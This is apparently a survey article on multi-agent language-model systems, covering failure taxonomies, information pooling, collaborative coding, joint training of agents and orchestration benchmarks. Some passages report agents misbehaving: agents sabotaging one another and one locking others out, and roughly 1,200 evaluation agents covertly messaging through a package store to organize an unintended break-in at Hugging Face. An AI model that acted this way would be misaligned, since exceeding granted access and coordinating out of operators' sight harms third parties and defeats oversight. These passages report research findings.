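Researchers can also get reliable labels by causing the failure deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after researchers inserted a single error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested only the multi-agent runs in this dataset because attribution on the single-agent runs was already nearly perfect. A team's mistakes therefore seem harder to trace than a single agent's, and accuracy scores don't measure this difficulty. But inserted errors may be easier to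 spot than natural ones.

### Failures of teams or failures of models?

Cemri and colleagues argue that teams of agents need better organization as well as better models. They expect that capable agents, like skilled people, can fail badly in a poorly designed organization. Their main evidence is the ChatDev repair, which improved results without changing the model. They also think that clearer message formats won't fix misalignment, because an agent has to work out what the other agents know and need to know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

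The taxonomy gives this argument limited support. Only three of the 14 failure modes strictly require a second agent: taking over another agent's role, withholding information from it and ignoring its input. They make up 4.25% of the recorded failures. The total rises to about 13% with conversation resets and failures to ask for clarification, which can also happen between one agent and a user. A single agent can also repeat steps, break requirements, stop too early or check its work badly. In nearly nine in ten of the single-agent failures in Naagarajan and Streif's data, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable.

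Failures in theory of mind may explain only some of the misalignment. *ToMAS* (2026) searched MAST's misalignment traces for cases that clearly depended on one agent's understanding of another's state and would also work as test questions. It kept 39, which is an undercount of such failures because of the second requirement.

A team could still make ordinary failures more frequent. For instance, an agent that can't see a colleague's work is more likely to repeat it. MAST can't test this because it doesn't include single agents attempting the same tasks with the same model. Yang and Shi's customer-service study comes closer to that comparison, and its teams failed to make a required change about twice as often as single agents did. However, the orchestrator's context lacked tool descriptions, which may explain part of the increase.

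Newer models probably avoid some of the failures that came from weaknesses in older models. *MASLab* (2025) tested the framework AgentVerse with Qwen2.5-14B, a small 2024 model, and on two of three benchmarks more than half of the failures were answers in the wrong format. Agents should also lose conversation history less often now that they can compress their context, though this caused only 2.8% of the failures in MAST.

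Coordination problems have lasted longer. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' 2026 experiments, agents in self-organizing teams still interfered with each other's work, even though they ran on much newer models than MAST's. The experiments did not use MAST's labels, so they can't show whether such failures have become rarer, but they do show that a stronger model does not remove them.

The kinds of failure also change with the structure of the system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) is a taxonomy of failures among agents that keep their information private and work for different people or organizations. According to this taxonomy, when each agent has its own context, there is no lost history, conversation resets or repeated steps, which make up about a fifth of MAST's failures. That seems too strong for repeated steps, since single agents repeated themselves in OpenHands.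 Private agents also fail in ways that MAST does not list, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

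## Can agents pool separate information and work on shared material?

MAST recorded few cases of agents withholding information, but such cases are hard to spot in an ordinary trace. Psychologists avoid this problem by deciding in advance who knows what. In their hidden-profile tasks, the facts known to the whole group favour a wrong option, and the facts that favour the right one are split among the members.

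### A hiring decision

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben, and every strength counts equally. All four agents know three of Ana's strengths and one of Ben's. Each agent also knows one strength of Ben's that the others don't.

Each agent knows three of Ana's strengths and two of Ben's, so Ana looks better. Together, the agents know five of Ben's strengths, which makes him the better choice. Before the discussion, they would all vote for Ana, and more samples wouldn't help, because each agent is reasoning correctly from the facts it has. But an agent that hears two of the others' private facts should switch to Ben.

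This kind of task should suit a group, because the agents hold different information. In August 2026, Anthropic tested groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two hires or two properties, and ran 400 episodes per model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used five copies of the small Llama 3.1 model and four options. Each agent saw four shared criteria, which favoured a wrong option, and two of six further criteria. Li, Naito and Shirado built the broadest test, HiddenBench, from 65 tasks and tried it on 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, 2025).

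| Test | Group with split facts | One agent with all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | about 85% | nearly 100% |
| Anthropic, other models | 17% to 36% | nearly 100% |
| PACE, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 92.5% |
| HiddenBench, average of 15 models | 30.1% | 80.7% |

In Anthropic's test, every group except those built on Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss would have. The debate in *PACE* also scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and it used about 23,600 tokens per question, compared with 777 for the single model.

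People also have difficulty pooling separate information. On three HiddenBench tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, but people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared information much more than information only one member had.

### Why decisive facts don't reach the decision

A message can fail because its format leaves out information the agents need. Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only how likely it thinks a match is, both will report 50% and neither will learn anything. They can tell for certain whether the connectors match if they report the types instead.

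The sender may also not know which fact the other agent needs. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a manual and another had an error code to look up, with messages limited to 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual had to write first, the pair answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When it received the code first, they answered all 100. (A more compact way of writing out the manual worked just as well as asking.)

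Groups fail on HiddenBench mostly because agents don't mention all their facts. On 18 of its tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7%. When the software made every agent post all its facts at the start, they scored 92.6%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything worked much less well, with a score of 46.7% on a set of three tasks. *Silo-Bench* (2026) found a different problem in 1,620 experiments, in which agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine it. Both results can be right, because HiddenBench tasks require only a few short facts, which are easy to combine.

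Agents also hide their disagreements. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each agent for a private answer as well as a public one, and used the results to estimate three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often that agent's private answer then matches the majority's too.
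- *γ* is the net rate at which seeing disagreement moves agents to the right answer.

In their model, a small minority with the right answer can grow only if the gain from open disagreement, *(1 − c)γ*, exceeds the loss from conformity, *ca*. Rearranging gives a limit on *c*:

*c\* = γ / (γ + a)*

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%, so a group whose members hide their disagreement more often than that will stay with a wrong majority. This limit depends on whether the agents speak up, whereas the conformity threshold for debate depends on how accurate they already are.

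Across nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its own limit, though this was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. Instructions to answer honestly made agents hide their disagreement less and gain more from discussion. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often than others, but in private they adopted the majority's answer more readily. They gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, revealed the decisive clues more often but made worse use of them. The agents in these tests could post only one private clue per round and couldn't argue freely, so a normal conversation might work better.

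In *PACE*, every agent mentioned all its private criteria on only 6% of questions. A wrong consensus also made agents much less likely to change their minds. Once an agent's four peers all backed the same wrong option, the agent abandoned that option only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the software replaced the peers' messages with ones about other questions.

A simple procedure fixes much of this. Without telling the agents that their facts differed, Li, Naito and Shirado had each one state one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds. The agents then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 80%, and the scores of two Gemini models rose above 70%.

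### When one member knows best

A group can also settle on a worse answer after hearing the right one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four a classic exercise in which the members rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One agent on each team received NASA's own reasoning. The teams' ranking error was 79% larger than that agent's, and 82% larger when the teams had been told who the expert was.

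The transcripts suggest that the teams averaged their members' views. In one, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Larger teams diluted the expert's view more. Averaging also protected the teams when one member tried to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted that member's bad advice. The teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

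Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, some including newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of 100 questions. They reported that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an imaginary expert that is right whenever any member is right. The best real member is a fairer comparison, and the teams came much closer to it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the teams scored 28% and their best member 29%. The gap was large only in mathematics, at 10.5 points. When the teams were told which member was strongest on each question, they beat their best member on four of the five sets, but that hint depends on knowing the results in advance.

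### Eighty agents, one game

Agents that build something together have to keep their work compatible for hours, whereas agents that pool facts end with a single decision. In an Anthropic experiment, each swarm of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents added code by proposing changes, which then had to be merged into the main version of the game.

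The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did badly, and got worse as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents also worked on files that other agents had written.

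Human programmers often keep to their own files too, but this becomes a fault when the parts have to fit together, and here they didn't fit well. All the games were poor, with unplayable speeds and baffling interfaces. Assigning roles such as artistic direction and play testing, or appointing one agent chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic reports no single-agent attempt at the game, so the experiment can't show whether the swarms were worse than one agent or whether the models simply make bad games.

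### Two programmers, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents with a single agent on smaller jobs. Each of its 652 tasks requires adding two features to an existing program. The two agents each wrote one feature, working on separate copies of the code and sending each other messages, and software then merged their work. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. On a sample of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

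The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change, then failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and found three causes:

- In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing.
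- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

A partner's promise is hard to check without seeing its code. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* gives results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 50 of the tasks, with different ways of sharing work:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
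| Two agents, messages only | 13 |
| One agent writing both features | 24 |
| Two agents with a shared code repository | 28 |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and workspace | 31 |
| The same team without the task list | 20 |
| The same team without the shared workspace | 15 |

Like GPT-5 pairs, GPT-5.5 pairs solved only about half as many tasks as a single agent when they could only exchange messages. They caught up when they could also see each other's code.

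On the full set of tasks, CooperBench (2026) reports 61% for the lead-and-member team, 56% for one agent and 51% for a pair with a shared repository. The project has no token counts for these runs, so extra computing could explain the team's modest advantage. Much of the benefit seems to come from the lead agent, which spends about two more minutes fitting the two features together after the other agent has finished.

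Working in turn may be better still when features are closely entangled. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested 14 such pairs of features. Two agents working in parallel on a divided task solved two pairs, while one agent alone solved five. Two agents working in sequence also solved five, but solved eight when the first left a test that the second had to keep passing. Adding a test didn't help on another 14 pairs, where the second agent hadn't been breaking the first one's feature. The samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with Cognition's early preference for agents that work in sequence. The cases are also deliberately hard, since every pair of features in CooperBench touches some of the same files.

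### Copies that choose alike

Some collisions happen because the agents are too similar. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of one model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". They chose the same obvious name without copying one another because they were the same model in the same situation.

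A duplicate name is easy to fix, but agents' tendency to make the same choices can also waste a whole group's effort. When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each agent build something impressive, more than half the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited job queue all decided to submit requests automatically, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

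Anthropic expects less of this in practice because real agents will have different histories and come from different companies. Starting agents at different times or giving them different instructions should also reduce it for the same reason.

### Are better models losing these weaknesses?

Several models can. Mythos 5 scored much higher than earlier models on the hidden-profile test, and Sonnet 5 was much better than earlier models at working on shared files. Agents have also become better at settling conflicts. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible goals for the same piece of software, and the agents sabotaged one another with every model tested. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, though some of those truces came only after one agent had locked the others out.

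General ability doesn't reliably bring these improvements, however. On HiddenBench, neither a model's size nor its score when working alone predicted how well its groups did. Anthropic found that stronger models pooled facts better, but one model accounts for most of that trend. Mansuri and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning, which helps an agent working alone, can make it a worse member of a group. Anthropic sees no sign that the failures are permanent or that they will go away on their own.

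Forced disclosure and shared code produced large gains by changing the procedure and not the model, so a permanent barrier to pooling information and working on shared material is unlikely. But on a hidden-profile task, a group that shared perfectly would only match a single agent that had all the facts from the start. Splitting facts among agents makes sense when the facts won't fit in one context, or when their owners won't let a single agent see them all.

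## Does training models to work together beat prompting them to?

Debate rules, job titles and delegation instructions are all forms of prompting. A developer writes down how the agents should cooperate, and a model with fixed parameters follows the text as well as it can. In joint training, the group attempts a task, a program scores the result, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

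There is good reason to expect that training models to work together will help, because developers mostly reward models for solving problems alone. Solo training doesn't penalize a model for leaving a partner's question unanswered.

### Which agent earned the reward?

Suppose a researcher agent looks up a company's debt and a writer agent writes a report on it. Both receive a reward of 1 if the report is right and 0 if wrong. In one attempt, the researcher finds the right figure but the writer copies it incorrectly. Both get 0, so training makes the researcher's good search a little less likely. In another attempt, the researcher finds nothing but the writer happens to remember the figure. Both get 1, so training reinforces a useless search. Working out how much each agent contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

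Over many attempts these mistakes average out, because good searches lead to correct reports more often than bad ones do. But each attempt requires running the whole group, and the signal about any one decision gets weaker as runs get longer. In a survey of 84 works, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) notes that academic methods mostly train on runs of up to about 100 decisions, while the largest publicly described systems take thousands of steps.

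Assigning credit to the decision to start a subagent is especially hard. If the orchestrator starts one and the task succeeds, there is no run without the subagent to show whether the task would have succeeded anyway.

### Training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided much of this problem by training only one agent, the orchestrator. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an open model that can create subagents, write their instructions and run them in parallel. During training, the subagents run on earlier, frozen versions of the model. The orchestrator receives their reports much as it would search results, and training assigns all the credit and blame to its own decisions.

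The reward for this "parallel-agent reinforcement learning" has three parts:

*reward = task score + λ₁ × (bonus for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished)*

An orchestrator that delegates badly at first might soon settle into doing everything itself in sequence and never learn to delegate well. The bonus for starting subagents counters this, but it also encourages the orchestrator to start many that do nothing useful. The third term discourages that by rewarding finished subtasks. Moonshot lowers both weights, *λ₁* and *λ₂*, to zero during training, so by the end only the task score counts.

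Training also limits the number of "critical steps", which count only the longest branch of any parallel work:

*critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)*

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to delegate, three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and the orchestrator takes one more step to answer. That makes 54 steps in total but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. If the subagents split the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps, the critical steps fall to 20. The limit therefore encourages an even division of work. Extra subagents add no critical steps unless one takes longer than the current slowest, so the limit controls time but does little to control total computation.

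The table gives scores in percent. WideSearch tasks require compiling large tables of facts from the web, and the score reflects how complete and accurate the entries are. Swarm Bench is Moonshot's own test, built from tasks that suit parallel work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Trained swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
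| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm's lead over a single agent shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 when the software deletes the single agent's entire history each time it gets too long. Without these resets, the agent automatically fails any question that overflows its context window of 256,000 tokens. A single agent that can start again with an empty context therefore achieves about four-fifths of the swarm's gain.

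Even the 3.5-point lead does not come from a comparison at equal compute. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so a swarm with ten subagents could take up to 1,015. Kimi Team also report that the swarm was more accurate than the context-managed agent with fewer critical steps, but critical steps exclude the work of every subagent except the slowest.

The time savings are more convincing. On WideSearch, the single agent took about three times as long as the swarm to reach a low target score and 4.5 times as long to reach a high one.

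Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, so the orchestrator improved on the tasks it was trained on. But the benchmark scores compare a trained swarm with a single agent, so they don't show how much the training contributed. Measuring that would also require testing a swarm led by the same model before this training, with a prompt telling it to delegate.

### Are strong models good team members?

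Training one member of a group requires some measure of what that member adds. Feng and colleagues, whose comparison of twelve ways to combine models ranked debate near the top, used the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. This is the amount a member adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the group could form.

Suppose model A answers 50% of questions correctly alone, model B answers 40%, and together they answer 70%. If A comes first, it adds 50 points and B adds 20. If B comes first, it adds 40 and A adds 30. The averages are 40 for A and 30 for B, which add up to the group's 70.

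Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subgroup, or 256 combinations for eight models. Feng and colleagues therefore used a shortcut, the leave-one-out value, which is how far the full group's score drops when one member leaves. This takes only nine tests for eight models. In the example, the leave-one-out values are 30 points for A and 20 for B. These are lower than the Shapley values because the remaining model can answer some of the same questions as the missing one.

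They call this contribution a model's compositional strength, and found that it had little to do with how well the model did alone. They compared the two in 15 settings, combining each of five pools of models with each of three families of collaboration methods. The relationship was not statistically significant in 12 settings, and the correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three. No setting with large general-purpose models showed a significant relationship.

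Part of this result may come from using leave-one-out value as a shortcut for exact Shapley value. Under leave-one-out, a strong model gets little credit if other members have the same strengths. In a check on four small models, rankings by the two measures had a correlation of only 0.42, and a noisy measure makes any real relationship look weaker. Solo scores still seem to be a poor way to choose team members, but "uncorrelated" may be too strong.

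### Training one member of a fixed group

In compositional reinforcement learning, one model learns while the other members stay frozen. The obvious way to reward its contribution is to take the group's score, *R*, and subtract *b*, the score the others reach without it. That would mean running a second group for every question. Feng and colleagues show that this isn't necessary, because of how the training algorithm works. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes several attempts at the same question and reinforces each one according to how far it beats the average attempt:

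*(R of this attempt − b) − average of (R − b) = R of this attempt − average R*

Because *b* is the same for every attempt at a question, subtracting it doesn't change how far each attempt scores from the average. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, each is 0.5 from the average, and it still is after 0.4 is subtracted from all of them. The Shapley value therefore explains why this is a sensible goal, but in practice training rewards the model whenever the group succeeds. *b* cancels only if the other members stay frozen, since otherwise it would change during training.

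Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, to work with three larger open models, including Kimi K3. They trained it separately for each of eight tasks in each of three kinds of group. The first was LLM-Blender, in which every model answers, a ranker orders the answers and another model merges the best ones. The second was ordinary debate. The third was SLM-MUX, in which each model answers three times and the system bases its choice on all the answers. The table shows average scores in percent.

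| How the learner was prepared | Alone | LLM-Blender | Debate | SLM-MUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.4 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Prompt explaining how the group works | 49.8 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Training on its own successful group runs | 52.4 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Rewards for its own answers (best of two methods) | 52.6 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Rewards for the group's answers | 52.3 to 54.7 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

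Training with group rewards raised the average score by 4.0 to 5.4 points over the untrained model and by 1.9 to 4.0 points over prompting, which is the most direct evidence that training beats prompting. It produced the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and group and tied for best in one more. Most individual gains are too small to be certain of on their own, since the whole 95% interval lay above the untrained model's score in only 11 combinations.

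Training models to work together beat ordinary solo training by 3.2 points in LLM-Blender and 3.6 in SLM-MUX. In debate the advantage was 1.1 points, which could be chance. Solo training usually helped the group too, but on a multilingual test, one solo method raised the model's own score by 6.2 points and lowered its SLM-MUX group's score by 3.6.

The records suggest that after training, the group was more likely to keep the learner's correct answers. The share of all test questions that the learner answered correctly alone but the group got wrong fell from about 5% to about 4%. The learner also did less harm to the group's answers. On one chemistry question, the untrained learner was wrong and all three partners were right, yet the system adopted the learner's answer. After training, the learner agreed with its partners. On another question, its contribution shrank from about 34,000 characters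 to 4,000, so the merging model had much less to read.

Some of what the model learned carried over to new tasks. On 40 olympiad problems it had not trained on, the system solved only three more after training with group rewards (a gain of 7.5 points), but eight and ten fewer after the two kinds of solo training (losses of 20 and 25 points).

The training budgets were similar but not equal. Both kinds of training used the same infrastructure, learning rate and length limits, but every attempt by the group also involved three larger models. The comparison at test time was between groups of the same design, so it can show that one way of preparing a member is better than another. It can't show that the group beats a single model, perhaps one of the larger partners, given the same total budget.

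### Training every member

When all the agents learn at once, each has to adapt to partners that are also changing. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and Guo (2025) had several models debate each question and trained them together. The reward was a verifier's score for the answers and the discussion, with bonuses for messages that corrected or persuaded others. In terms of the conformity threshold for debate, these bonuses should raise the rate at which a round corrects wrong agents. But they depend on an accurate verifier, because an agent can also persuade others of a wrong answer.

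Park and colleagues found that training the models individually was not enough to make them collaborate well. Training them together improved the group's results on several benchmarks and in subject areas outside the training data. The study compared two ways of preparing a group, so it leaves open whether one well-trained model could have done better with the same amount of computing.

*MALT* (2024), an earlier method, assigns credit with a tree of attempts. A generator writes several answers to a question, a verifier writes several critiques of each answer, and a refiner writes several final answers from each critique. With three branches at every stage, one question produces 3 answers, 9 critiques and 27 final answers. The method checks the final answers and uses the results to judge the earlier outputs. A critique counts as good if it tends to lead to correct final answers, even if the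 generator's answer was wrong. Each agent then trains on the better and worse examples from its own role. This handles the researcher and writer problem well, but the number of outputs grows quickly, so a fair comparison would let a single model learn from 39 outputs per question too.

Most later work adapts GRPO to groups. According to Zhang, MAGRPO gives every agent the same team reward. The study *Dr. MAS* found that the simplest version of this approach becomes unstable. To address this, it compares each agent's outputs only with other outputs from the same agent. If a system calls its checker only on difficult questions, for example, the checker's outputs will tend to get low rewards, and an average shared by all agents would penalize it for getting harder questions. M-GRPO calculates separate learning signals for the main agent and its subagents, and MATPO trains one model to play both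 planner and worker.

Shared rewards can also encourage free-riding, in which an agent contributes almost nothing but receives full credit for the group's success. To address this, some methods estimate each agent's Shapley value or change one message to see whether the result changes. Both require many extra runs, which take a great deal of computation with large groups.

### Would a single agent have gained as much?

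A group might improve after joint training simply because its model has become better at the task. To test this, researchers can give a single agent the same training and then let it use as much computing as the group. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) sets up this kind of comparison, with the same base model, training algorithm and number of training steps for both. It then uses the single-trained model in several ways:

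- A vote among three of its answers shows what extra samples can achieve.
- A much longer answer, or further turns if an answer was cut off, shows what extra length can achieve.
- Putting the same model in every role of the group's workflow shows whether the roles needed joint training at all.

The vote equalizes the number of samples but not the number of tokens, so even this design doesn't fully equalize compute. Feng and colleagues ran something close to the last control when they placed their solo-trained model in the group, and the group-trained model beat it on average. They didn't run an equivalent of the first two controls.

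A related experiment left the models' parameters fixed and used an automatic search to improve the agents' instructions. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), the search raised a single agent's success rate by 9.7 points and a team's by 11.2. The 1.5-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.80). When the team had two to three times as much compute, it and the single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of tasks. Most of the benefit came from optimizing the instructions, and dividing the work among several agents added nothing measurable.

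### When should joint training need less data?

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, approach the question through learning theory. They ask how many training examples guarantee a result within a small distance *ε* of the best possible one. Let *d* be the number of adjustable parameters in a single agent, *K* the number of agents in a team, and *d₁* to *d_K* the number of parameters in each of them. Leaving out some slowly changing terms, the number of examples grows in proportion to:

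- *d / ε²* for a single agent
- *(largest of d₁ … d_K) / ε²* for a team whose subtasks are independent
- *K² × (d₁ + … + d_K) / ε²* for a team whose subtasks depend on each other

Suppose three agents each have a third of the single agent's parameters. With independent subtasks, the team needs about a third as many examples as the single agent, because each agent learns only its own part and all three can learn from the same examples. With dependent subtasks, the formula gives nine times as many, because an early agent's errors affect everything that follows.

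Developers can also treat dependent subtasks as independent. If this distorts the reward by at most *α*, the *ε²* in the formula becomes *(ε − 2α)²*. With *ε* = 0.10 and *α* = 0.02, the team needs about 2.8 times as many examples as it would without distortion, which cancels nearly all of its threefold advantage. If *α* reaches 0.05, the guarantee no longer holds.

Su and Wu tested the predictions on artificial data and on GSM8K, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team learned faster than the single agent when the subtasks were separate questions joined together, but slower when one agent had to think about a problem and the next had to solve it. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams of fixed models did well on finance tasks and badly on crafting tasks.

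The theory is less favourable to real teams than the threefold saving suggests. That saving comes from using smaller agents, and it disappears if each agent has as many adjustable parameters as the single agent would. The analysis also assumes that credit assignment is already solved, because it gives each agent a reward for its own part of the work. The formulas are upper limits on the examples needed, so the factor of nine describes the worst case rather than the expected result.

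### How well do current models orchestrate?

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight tasks with 50 examples each. The tasks included downloading batches of files, finding the cause of a computer failure and writing long surveys. An orchestrator had to create subagents, choose a model for each from a shared pool, and combine their results. It could not use tools or answer by itself.

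GPT-5.4 did best, with an average score of 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained to lead a swarm, came ninth with 32.8. It ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. On the benchmark's wide-search task, built from the same WideSearch data on which Moonshot reported good results, Kimi scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.7.

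This doesn't mean the training failed. Kimi had learned to lead copies of itself using Moonshot's software, and here it led other companies' models under different rules. Zhang warns that a model trained inside one piece of software may behave quite differently in another. Kimi also came second on two of the three tasks that depend on choosing and instructing subagents. Its tendency to work in parallel seems to have transferred more reliably than its ability to make that work useful.

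A language model also graded how well each orchestrator split up tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Combining was the weakest skill overall. Moonshot's two temporary bonuses reward starting subagents and finishing subtasks, so only the final task score rewards its orchestrator for combining results well.

Prompting can still improve, too. Gao and colleagues had a model summarize earlier runs into notes covering useful workflows, practical tips and the strengths of each available subagent model, then gave the notes to the orchestrator. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.3 to 6.5 points on four tasks without any training. Notes from GPT-5.4's runs also helped four other models in 14 of 16 cases. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with its tasks.

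*SwarmBench* can't show whether orchestration beats a single strong model, because it didn't test GPT-5.4 alone. Its single-agent tests covered only the weaker models in the subagent pool. The best of these, GPT-5 mini, averaged 24.4, less than half of GPT-5.4's score as an orchestrator.

### A forecast from 2025

In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would stop writing detailed rules for teams of agents and start training models to coordinate. It compared such rules to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to prompts until better training made it unnecessary. Its example was Anthropic's research system, whose prompt specified the agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI argued that an agent working on the task is better placed to make these choices. It said it would not be surprised by major announcements of models trained this way within one or two years.

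Kimi K2.5 fits that description and appeared within six months. Its orchestrator decides which subagents to create and what to tell them, with no fixed list of roles. According to Zhang, its successor, K2.6, can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps. But Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, and the subagents report back to it without learning to work with one another. Developers still limit how many steps each agent can take. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

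Epoch AI's two-year forecast, which runs until August 2027, is harder to check for the largest American laboratories. Zhang's survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic had described how Codex and Claude Code run parallel agents but had not disclosed whether they trained their models to coordinate. OpenAI's newer setting that lets ChatGPT delegate without being asked could come from training, better instructions or both.

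## What have large groups of agents produced on open-ended goals?

Most of the experiments so far gave agents a task with a known answer or a clear end. Goals such as "build a web browser" or "find a faster algorithm" have neither, and developers have put hundreds or even thousands of agents to work on them for days. A result counts as the group's own accomplishment, and not just that of a good model or a patient engineer, if it meets three conditions:

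- **A checkable product.** Someone can measure the result without relying on a demonstration or on the agents' own reports.
- **Little human steering.** The agents made most of the important decisions themselves.
- **An advantage over one agent.** A single agent with the same budget would not have got as far.

### Simulated societies

The best-known early examples had no product to check. In *Generative Agents* (2023), researchers at Stanford University and Google put 25 agents, running on ChatGPT, in a small simulated town. They told one agent that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news reached 13 of the 25, and five of the 12 agents she invited came. *Project Sid* (2024), by the start-up Altera, put groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft, where they took on different jobs, voted on taxes and spread a joke religion.

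Both projects used models that are now several generations old, and both measured whether behaviour looked social, for example by counting how many agents had heard a piece of news. But the researchers had supplied the tax system, the religion's first priests and the idea for the party. Language models are also trained on many stories about parties, elections and religions, so a single model could probably have written a story with the same events.

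AI Village, which began in April 2025, gave its agents real goals, such as raising money for charity. Four agents, which each had a computer and shared a group chat, raised about $2,000 in a month. That sum is easy to check, but viewers could give the agents advice in the chat, and no single agent attempted the same job for comparison.

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million members. The security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind those accounts and no way to verify that an "agent" was an AI. It is therefore hard to say how much of the forum's content came from agents acting on their own.

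A later case involved much less human direction. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They used these messages to organize a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within days, one agent had taken a leading role in assigning tasks, and the group had separate workstreams, recruiters and cryptographic signatures. The operators had intended none of this. The case shows that agents can organize themselves on a large scale without being told to, but not whether one agent could have broken in alone.

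### A compiler from sixteen agents

Groups of agents have also written software, which is easier to judge than a society. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project from early 2026 in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no orchestrator and could not message each other. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, wrote the code, merged it with the others' work and started again with an empty context.

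Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

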